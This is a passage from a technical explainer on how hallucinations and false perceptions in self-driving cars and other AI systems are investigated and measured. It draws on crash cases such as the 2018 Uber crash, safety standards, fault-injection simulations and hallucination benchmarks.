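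The rear-end share is about twice the share for human drivers, but the number of rear-end crashes per mile may not be twice as high, because a car that rarely causes other kinds of crash will also have a high share. A rear-end crash also does not prove that the car braked suddenly. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) analysed 168 California reports from 2014 to 2019 and found that the automated car was already stopped in 41 per cent of crashes and slowing down in only 10 per cent.

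The figure for nonexistent objects is more relevant, but California's crash form contains a description written by the company, not the sensor record. A description can establish that a car stopped for no visible reason. It is much weaker evidence that a network hallucinated an object, because a reflection could also make the car stop. Crash reports alone therefore can't support Cummings's claim, made in an interview with the podcast The Deep View, that the hallucination problem in computer vision is the same as in generative AI.

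### Checking the sensors

Suppose a car brakes hard from 50 kilometres an hour at an empty crossing, and the investigator has a complete log. The investigator can start with the hardware diagnostics, which list failed self-tests, dropped frames and recent calibrations. A fault code at the moment of braking makes a sensor fault the leading explanation, although the fault may be unrelated to the braking.

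A diagnostic test can rule out only the faults that its designers anticipated. The installation test on the Lion Air 737 MAX, for example, missed the replacement sensor's error. A sensor can also work properly but have a poor view. Tesla's software was supposed to detect when poor visibility had degraded its performance and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a preliminary evaluation, investigated its failure to do so.

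The investigator then looks for the pedestrian in the raw images and lidar points. If there is a human shape or a strong echo at the reported position, the network did not produce the detection from nothing, and the investigator next looks for a physical source, such as a shop window or a poster. If the data contain only empty road at that position, the cause was not a reflection or a projected figure. Calibration drift is still possible, because a real woman on the pavement may appear correctly in the image while the software places her in the lane, so the search should cover the whole scene. Ideally, the searcher would not know what the software had reported, since anyone told to expect a pedestrian in a dark patch is more likely to find one.

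Comparing data from different kinds of sensor can settle some doubtful cases. If a lidar pulse passed through the place where the pedestrian supposedly stood and came back from the road behind, that is good evidence that the place was empty. The lack of a radar echo is weaker evidence, because people reflect radar poorly. Agreement between sensors isn't conclusive either. A shop window reflects both visible light and laser pulses, so a camera and a lidar may both record the same reflection of a pedestrian. The investigator can't make this comparison if the car has only cameras.

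Sometimes the comparison shows that a model overrode correct sensor data. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise explained that a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected lidar data that showed the bus correctly. The bus was real, but its reported position came from the model and contradicted the sensor record. This fits the narrow sense of hallucination quite well, even though the car failed to stop in time rather than braking for a phantom obstacle.

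### Replaying the drive

If the raw data contain no pedestrian, the investigator can run them through the same version of the software again. The replay has to begin several seconds before the braking, because a tracker's output depends on earlier frames. If the phantom pedestrian returns, the investigator no longer needs a momentary problem in the car's computer, such as corrupted memory, to explain it. If it does not return, such a problem becomes more likely, as long as the log is complete and the software always gives the same output for the same input.

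Replaying the input through a different version of the network can show whether the error depends on one network's training. Several models give a better test than two. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran images of stop signs through five detectors to see how fog, low sun and obstructions affected detection. They set any score below 0.20 to zero, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five scores.

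The same calculation could help find the source of a phantom. If one detector gives it a score of 0.6 and the other four give it zero, the mean is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the error is probably specific to one model. If all five give it 0.6, the standard deviation is zero. This agreement would not prove that the object exists, because the detectors Vassilev and colleagues used had all been trained on the same image collection, so they could all make the same mistake.

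Replays also become less reliable once the two versions would act differently. If the new version would have braked a second earlier, the car would have been in a different position from then on, so the recorded images no longer show what its cameras would have captured, and the investigator needs a simulator for the rest of the sequence.

### From the object list to the brakes

The investigator also needs to check whether the false pedestrian was on the list the planner received. If the list was correct, the braking had another cause, such as a wrong prediction, a planning error or a map with the wrong speed limit.

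A wrong prediction led a Cruise robotaxi to stop in the middle of a left turn in June 2022. IEEE Spectrum reports that the software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although it was travelling too fast to do so. The Prius went straight on and hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both vehicles. To a passenger, the stop might have looked like phantom braking, but an investigator searching the list for a nonexistent object would have found that the Prius was real.

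If the phantom was on the list, the investigator can delete it and run the planner again. Nascimento and colleagues do the reverse, adding false objects to see how a car responds. If the planner no longer brakes, the phantom was necessary for the braking. If it brakes just as hard, something else was enough to cause it. If it brakes less hard, the phantom explains only the difference. For example, a planner might slow at 1 metre per second squared for any crossing and at 3.2 when the list includes a pedestrian.

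A false pedestrian detection can trigger braking that would be unwarranted even for a real pedestrian. For example, if the list placed the false pedestrian on the far pavement, walking away from the road, the planner should not have braked hard. The perception error still needs attention, but a change to the planner would also prevent unnecessary braking for real pedestrians.

### Which safety standard applies

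Two international standards divide these causes between them. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, whether from random hardware failures or systematic mistakes such as programming bugs. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system's specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. In this standard, a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes the inadequacy, such as a low sun.

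When a network reports a pedestrian in an uncorrupted image of an empty road, the computer has usually calculated correctly and the network has behaved as it was trained to, so ISO 21448 applies. If a memory error changed one of the network's stored values and caused the false detection, ISO 26262 would apply, even though the network's output might be identical.

| Cause of the braking | Typical evidence | Main standard | Likely remedy |
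|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned lidar | The lidar and camera put the same object in different places | ISO 26262 | Repair or recalibration |
| Corrupted memory | The phantom disappears when the same software runs again | ISO 26262 | Repair, or better error checking |
| Radar ghost | The radar record contains an echo, but the camera shows no object there | ISO 21448 | Filtering that accounts for reflections |
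| Phantom from sound data | The record shows an empty road, and the phantom returns on replay | ISO 21448 | Retraining, or confirmation by a second sensor |
| Wrong prediction about a real car | The object list is correct | ISO 21448 | A better prediction model or a changed planner |

The division is not always this clear. ISO 26262 defines a malfunction relative to the design intent, and nobody can write down everything that should count as a pedestrian. A developer could argue that a phantom broke no written requirement, while a critic could reply that any car is meant to ignore shadows. The word "fault" adds to the confusion, because Avizienis and colleagues use it broadly, while an engineer who says "there was no fault" may mean only that no component malfunctioned.

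### Changing labels in the 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and Uber played back the sensor information for NTSB investigators. The system reported no sensor failures on that trip, and engineers had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier.

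The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
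| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman who had been crossing the road steadily as a new object with no history of movement several times. The software treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

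The radar and lidar both detected Herzberg, and the system tracked her until the impact, so it would be misleading to say that the car hallucinated. Some of the labels it gave her were false, and a definition that includes wrong labels would count them as hallucinations. But an engineer looking for invented content could easily overlook the rule that discarded her earlier positions when her label changed. Training the detector to report fewer doubtful objects might even have delayed its detection of her. Uber instead changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes. Because no malfunction was reported, ISO 21448 would be the more relevant standard today.

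Uber's worry about phantom braking also affected the last moments before the crash. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or leave the human operator to take over, but it didn't alert her. She had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

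The delay probably mattered less than the lost history. By a rough calculation, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles an hour, given the software's limit on how quickly braking could increase. But at the first detection, the car was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped within about 40 metres.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber later claimed to the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, within 1.6 seconds of the first radar detection. Because Uber had changed the system extensively, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

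### When the evidence runs out

All of these checks depend on data that the manufacturer usually controls. NHTSA had to send Tesla formal information requests in 2022 and 2024, and the NTSB relied on Uber for the playback. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examines what keeps companies from sharing such data. If a car saved its object list but not its raw images, an investigator can establish that a false object caused the braking, but not whether it originated in the sensor or the network.

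Several causes can contribute to one event. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes tests of Apollo, an open driving system, in which the researchers investigated harmful outcomes by hand. They found inadequate networks, design flaws, and combinations of bad code and poor perception. In one simulated crash, the detection rate was only about 45 per cent during the last four seconds. It rose to 100 per cent about half a second before impact, too late to prevent the crash.

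The deletion test can fail when more than one cause is sufficient. Suppose the list contains two phantom pedestrians, and either one alone would make the planner brake. Deleting just one leaves the braking unchanged, so an investigator who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither mattered. Deleting both reveals the cause, but a list of twelve has 4,096 combinations of entries to keep or delete.

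The deletion test is impossible in a car whose single network turns images directly into steering and braking, with no object list in between. Some of these networks also output an object list, but the braking does not necessarily depend on it.

If a car braked near a shadow, an investigator can paint the shadow out of the images and run the network again, taking care not to introduce anything equally unfamiliar. If the braking stops, the shadow contributed to it. But this doesn't show whether the network treated the shadow as a pedestrian, a hole in the road, or simply a pattern that often preceded braking in its training data. In the last case, the network may have reacted badly to a real shadow without falsely detecting a pedestrian at any stage.

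## How does the definition change what an evaluation measures?

Suppose a test drive produces 100 false objects, 60 caused by the sensors and 40 by the learned model. A new version of the model reduces its 40 to 20, while the sensors still cause 60. An evaluator who checks the car's object list against the road finds that hallucinations have fallen by 20 per cent, from 100 to 80, while one who checks it against the sensor record finds a fall of 50 per cent, from 40 to 20.

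The first result also depends on where the test took place. Along a road with more metal barriers, the sensors might contribute 160 false objects instead of 60, and the same new model would reduce the total by only 10 per cent. The result against the sensor record would still be 50 per cent, which makes it the better measure of the model. The total matters more to a passenger, because a car can brake just as hard for a reflection as for an object the model invented.

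A better filter for radar ghosts would have the opposite effect. If it removed half of the original 60 sensor errors, the number of errors judged against the road would fall by 30 per cent, while the number judged against the sensor record would stay at 40. The car could even appear to get worse if the evaluator treats every strong echo as an object and counts the discarded ghosts as omissions. Liu and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask what a claimed 40 per cent reduction in hallucinations measures and whether it would carry over to another setting.

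### Adding false perceptions to a simulated crossing

To measure the effects of false perceptions, Nascimento and colleagues took vehicle positions from a simulator, added ordinary sensor noise, and altered the result before passing it to the planner.

In every run, a car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, between five vehicles that had right of way and reached 54 kilometres an hour. The planner predicted when the junction would be empty, chose the nearest gap the car could reach within the speed limit, and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. A run ended when the car crossed, collided or stopped permanently.

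The researchers completed 18,356 runs, 9,661 of them with injected errors. The table compares these runs with the other 8,695. The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one.

| Injected error | Collision odds relative to no injection | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection of one vehicle | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 |
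| Angular drift of 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 |
| Linear drift (wrong distances) | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 |
| All types together | 3.09 | 2.51 to 3.85 |

The regression figures imply that about 1.3 per cent of ordinary runs and about 3.9 per cent of runs with injection ended in a collision. Linear drift had no statistically significant effect, but that is not good evidence that it is harmless. It was tested in only one configuration, and therefore in about 480 runs, and its interval includes the estimate for phantoms.

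The two most dangerous errors are omissions, which many definitions of hallucination exclude. Leaving them out would lower the overall figure from 3.09 to about 2.3, assuming every configuration had about the same number of runs. Angular drift would then be the most dangerous hallucination, and a reader of only that result might conclude that calibration deserves more attention than missed vehicles.

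The overall figure also depends on how often the researchers chose to inject errors, because it averages results across injection probabilities of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent. At 1 and 5 per cent, the collision odds did not differ significantly from normal, while at 50 per cent they were 8.53 times as high.

In half of the configurations, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the injected error lasted for the whole run or never occurred. The average probability of an error was 18 per cent, so about four out of five of these runs should have had none. The average risk therefore understates the danger of an error that does occur. If the unaffected runs were as safe as the ordinary ones, roughly one in five of the affected runs ended in a collision.

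The same calculation shows a problem with the study's other measure, the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle. That distance averaged 8.62 metres without injection and was 1.73 metres shorter in this half of the experiment. If four out of five runs were unaffected, the distance in the rest would have had to shrink by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the original 8.62 metres. Either something other than the injected errors differed between the two groups, or the description of the procedure is incomplete. The collision results are more credible because the odds of a collision rose steadily with the probability of an error, whereas the distance shrank by almost the same amount at 1 per cent (1.62 metres) as at 50 per cent (1.77 metres).

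### One junction and one planner

All the crossing vehicles came from the left, so the effect of a perception error depended on its direction. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the collision odds to 7.23 times the normal level, but none of the rotations to the left had a significant effect. The blind regions were all on the left, and one on the right would presumably have done little.

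In one setting, errors seemed to make the car safer. When the missed or phantom vehicle was third in line, the odds of a collision were 0.24 times the normal odds. There were about three collisions in some 970 runs, compared with about 12 expected at the ordinary rate. Nascimento and colleagues think the vehicles' starting positions and speeds probably explain the difference. A false third vehicle might make the planner wait for a later and larger gap. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared 17 configurations with the ordinary runs. The published figure combines phantoms with missed vehicles, so it does not show which of them reduced the risk.

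A car that stops permanently at the junction never collides, so the collision count records it as a success. The researchers recommend that future studies also report how often the car fails to cross. The simulation may also make phantom vehicles look less dangerous than they are, because it has no traffic behind the car that could hit it when it brakes for one.

A different simulation gives some support for ranking missed vehicles above phantoms. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a car followed another along a highway, and the vehicle in front sometimes disappeared from the perception output. When it was missing for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds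 late on average. A controller that kept the vehicle's history, as Uber's later software did when an object's label changed, might have avoided some of them. The harm from a missed detection therefore depends partly on the planner.

In stop-and-go traffic, the same errors caused fewer collisions but many more near misses. The distance to the vehicle in front fell below one metre in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent under normal perception. An evaluation that counted only collisions would have recorded much less of this effect.

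### Where testers introduce an error

If *W* is the actual surroundings, *S* the sensors and *P* the perception software, the planner receives

*Ŵ* = *P*(*S*(*W*)).

A tester can corrupt the output of *S*, as a real sensor fault would, and let the perception software process it. Nascimento and colleagues instead change *Ŵ* directly. A third approach, the *perception error model*, replaces *P*(*S*(*W*)) with a simpler function that turns the true surroundings into a plausible faulty version of them. Developers can fit this function to errors recorded from a real system.

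Corrupting the sensor data is the only one of the three methods that shows whether the software can cope with a fault. For example, a frozen camera may produce no false object if the tracker detects that the image has stopped changing. But the result applies to only one combination of sensors and software, and is only as realistic as the simulated fault. According to Nascimento and colleagues, test systems such as AVFI and Kayotee use this method, simulating failed sensors or disturbing a neural network's inputs.

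Changing the object list lets a tester use the same test on cars with different sensors, but it doesn't show how often a given false perception occurs or whether the real software would ever produce it. In the intermittent half of the crossing experiment, the software decided afresh every 14.5 milliseconds whether to inject the error. At a probability of 50 per cent, an affected vehicle would vanish for about 29 milliseconds at a time, many times a second. Real detection errors tend to last much longer, and a tracker would normally smooth out such brief ones before they reached the planner.

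A perception error model can make the timing of simulated errors more realistic. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames overall, but in 80 per cent of frames that follow a miss, so its misses come in runs. A model with two states, "detected" and "lost", and a probability of moving between them can imitate those runs. Developers can also make the probabilities depend on distance and on whether another object blocks the view. A simulated car then encounters errors about as often, and for about as long, as the real system would.

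*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) explains that these models are meant to represent the uncertainty that AI perception introduces, rather than to reproduce the mapping from inputs to outputs more accurately. A model might therefore predict how often pedestrians go undetected at 40 metres in the dark, but not whether the camera or the network is responsible. It also can't be relied on for conditions missing from the recordings. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some of these models calculate errors only for objects that exist in the simulation. Such models can omit or misplace a vehicle but cannot invent one, so tests that use them never expose the car to phantom objects.

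An estimate of overall risk needs both the frequency of an error and its consequences. If phantoms were ten times as common as missed vehicles and each was half as likely to cause a collision, phantoms would cause five times as many collisions. A perception error model can supply the frequency, and the crossing experiment can supply the consequences for one junction.

### How large an error counts

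Many false claims are numerical, unlike a false vehicle, which is either on the list or not. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) study software that operates a simulated electricity network. One program forecasts load and available renewable power at each point in the network, a second estimates the voltages, and a third, a small language model, decides how to charge the batteries and how much renewable generation to cut. Each passes its numbers to the next without indicating how uncertain they are.

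They define a numerical claim *v* as a hallucination if

|*v* − *v*\*| > *ε*,

where *v*\* is the value that physically occurs and *ε* is a tolerance. For power, the tolerance is 10 per cent of the device's rating. For voltage it is 1 per cent of the nominal value, which is 200 volts on a 20-kilovolt line. A smaller difference is ordinary error. Because they chose these limits themselves, Bahi and Masrur recalculated the rates with every tolerance halved and doubled. The table covers hallucinations that the programs produced on their own, as a percentage of claims for the forecaster and of time steps for the language model.

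| Type of hallucination | Half tolerance | Chosen tolerance | Double tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of load | 3.315 | 0.463 | 0.016 |
| Forecast of renewable power | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Language model's stated highest voltage | 1.242 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model's stated cut in generation | 1.322 | 0.361 | 0.000 |
| Language model's unsafe action | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.000 |

For the same forecasts, halving the tolerance makes load hallucinations seven times as common, and doubling it makes them 1/29 as common. The tolerance also changes which problems appear. At half the chosen tolerance, the language model misstates the voltage almost as often as the cut in generation, but at the chosen tolerance it never misstates the voltage.

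The choice of unit matters almost as much. The forecaster was outside the tolerance in 0.46 per cent of its load claims, but 17.3 per cent of its messages contained at least one such error, because each message covers nearly 100 points in the network. If the errors had been independent, about 36 per cent of messages would have contained one. The actual rate is lower because the errors cluster, with two or three in each affected message.

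A tolerance can also determine which hallucination detector seems best. Bahi and Masrur trained theirs on examples labelled according to the tolerances and compared it with methods that were not given them. They altered some of the messages and scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Their detector scored 0.846. A method that recalculates each answer several times and checks for disagreement scored 0.830, but 0.874 once it was given the tolerances. The researchers report that the test was too small to establish which was better. The second method had seemed weaker because, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, all of its false alarms were messages that had in fact been altered, but by less than the tolerance. An operator looking for any interference would have wanted those alarms.

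These scores exclude messages whose only hallucinations arose naturally. When Bahi and Masrur included them, their detector's score fell to 0.457. An error in the forecast for a single point barely shows in the measurements taken at the same time, so it is much harder to detect than most of the injected errors.

In simulations where the programs controlled the network, only 3 of 257 episodes of upstream error (false forecasts or voltage estimates) led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions began with false output from the language model. Counting every false claim equally would hide this.

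### Tests with a fully specified world

Liu and colleagues avoid disputes about the facts by testing language models in settings where software can determine the correct answer. *HalluWorld* contains 839 questions about simulated grid worlds, 350 about chess positions and 529 about recorded command-line sessions. *HEAL*, by comparison, checked a household robot's goals against a list of objects that might contain mistakes.

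The questions fall into five groups: what is directly visible, what was visible earlier, what an action would cause, what the evidence cannot determine, and combinations of these. Chess omits questions that the evidence cannot determine, since the whole board is normally known. The table gives the percentage of answers the benchmark counts as hallucinations. The chess column is for tests without misleading extra information.

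| Model | Grid worlds | Chess | Command line | Command line, evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 23.1 |
| o3 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 | 39.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3 | 44.5 | 56.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 62.9 | 38.4 | 47.1 |

Kimi K2.6 hallucinated less than GPT-4o in the grid worlds and much more on the command line, so calling either model more reliable in general would be misleading. The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions. GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer to almost a quarter of the command-line questions that the evidence could not settle. Without that group of questions, its overall command-line rate would have been about 1.6 per cent instead of 5.9.

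The questions whose right answer is "cannot determine" don't quite follow the definition the benchmark is based on. Under that definition, a claim is a hallucination only if it is false in the reference world. But the benchmark marks every definite answer to these questions as wrong, including a guess that happens to be true. This is a sensible test for an agent that might act on its guess, but it measures whether the model claims more than its view supports, not whether the claim is false.

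In other respects, the benchmark uses the word broadly. Its hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers, so a model that miscalculates the result of two chess moves has hallucinated, though many people would call that a reasoning error. Liu and colleagues found that the groups of questions produced very different patterns of failure. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong about visible facts 0.4 per cent of the time and about the effects of actions 25.3 per cent of the time.

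A simulated world also lets researchers change what a model observes while keeping the facts the same. In one grid world, adding an accurate notice-board raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 28.4 to 42.0 per cent. GPT-5.5's error rate was 1.1 per cent when the software presented the world as a list of objects and 21.3 per cent when it used a format that included earlier observations. The second format may have contained more of the hard questions, because its results across the models closely resemble those for questions about the effects of actions.

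The reference world is less reliable for the command-line questions. A language model wrote them from records of the files and commands, and the researchers kept only those it rated both answerable and difficult. The sessions came from a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, so the tested models' error rates don't show how often they would hallucinate while doing the work themselves. In the grid worlds, Liu and colleagues compared answers given during navigation with answers about identical recorded routes. Reasoning models often made fewer errors while navigating, though navigation could increase memory errors.

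Real driving has no complete record like the simulator's. People have to label the scenes, usually from the car's own sensor data, so the reference will contain errors that *HalluWorld* can mostly avoid.

### Precision, recall and errors per hour

Precision, the share of a detector's reports that are correct, depends on how many real objects there are. Suppose a detector reports 10 phantoms in an hour. On a busy street where it also reports 9,990 real objects, its precision is 99.9 per cent. On a quiet road where it also reports 90 real objects, its precision is only 90 per cent. The number of false positives per hour is the same in both places and better describes how often the car might brake unnecessarily.

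An hourly rate of false positives needs a rule for counting them. The 19-second phantom described by Kaul and colleagues appeared in 39 frames, so it could count as 39 false positives or as one. Counting frames gives more weight to phantoms that last longer, but it makes the result depend on the frame rate. The hourly rate doesn't measure missed objects, so a detector that never reports anything would score zero, the best possible result.

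Recall has a similar weakness. In the case studied in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the tracker forgets a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Suppose two detectors each miss that car in 50 of 1,000 frames, so both have a recall of 95 per cent. If the first detector's misses are evenly spread, the tracker never loses the car, but 14 consecutive misses by the second lead to a crash.

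These measures also ignore where an object is. As Kaul and colleagues point out, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane costs a detector as much as missing one 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They therefore estimate how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. For a phantom at distance *R*, the required deceleration is

*a* = Δ*v*² / (2(*R* − Δ*v* *t*)),

where Δ*v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the phantom and *t* is the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards a stationary phantom 30 metres ahead would have to brake at 3.7 metres per second squared. At 100 metres, it would need only 1.0.

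Kaul and colleagues score a phantom by multiplying the average deceleration by the phantom's duration, which gives a total loss of speed. They score a missed object by the highest deceleration needed at any moment. In one recording, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, and the required braking peaked at 2.4 metres per second squared. Across the two driving datasets they used, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error.

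The calculated loss of speed can be too high, because it multiplies the average braking in the frames where the phantom requires braking by the phantom's whole duration. A phantom that lasts 10 seconds but requires braking at 2 metres per second squared for only 2 seconds would score 20 metres per second instead of 4. The calculation also uses recordings in which the car did not react to the error. The car with the 19-second phantom was travelling at about 8 metres per second and scored a loss of 7.2. If it had braked that much, it would have almost stopped, and the later frames would have looked quite different.

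Kaul and colleagues present their measures as a way to find errors that deserve closer study, not as a substitute for tests in which the car reacts. They also keep the measures separate because loss of speed and peak deceleration have different units. A developer choosing between fewer phantoms and fewer missed vehicles still has to decide how much unnecessary braking is acceptable to avoid one emergency stop.

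### What to report with a hallucination rate

The studies differ in almost everything that determines a rate.

| Study | Reference | View | Unit counted | Tolerance | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nascimento and colleagues | Simulated traffic | Altered vehicle positions | Runs with a collision | None | Two of the six error types |
| Bahi and Masrur | Simulated electricity network | Measurements and earlier programs' messages | Claims or messages | Set for each quantity | An unreadable message counts as a hallucination |
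| Liu and colleagues | Grid world, chess position or computer files | Text describing part or all of it | Answers | Answer must match | "Cannot determine" is sometimes the correct answer |
| Kaul and colleagues | Labelled recordings of roads | Recorded sensor data | Objects followed over time | Threshold for critical errors | Scored separately, by peak braking |

The sensors' view matters because a system may be wrong about something it had no chance to observe. If the labels include a pedestrian behind a parked van, where the car's sensors could not detect her, counting her as a missed detection measures the limits of the sensors as well as the quality of the model.

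A useful report on the test drive with 100 false objects would give both results, a fall from 100 to 80 against human labels of the road and a fall from 40 to 20 against the sensor record. It would state what the sensors could observe from the car's position, whether a phantom that lasted 39 frames counted once or 39 times, and how far an entry could be from the real vehicle's position before it counted as false. It would also give the number of missed objects before and after the change. If the new model removed 20 phantoms but missed 15 more pedestrians, the 20 and 50 per cent reductions in false objects would not reflect the additional misses.
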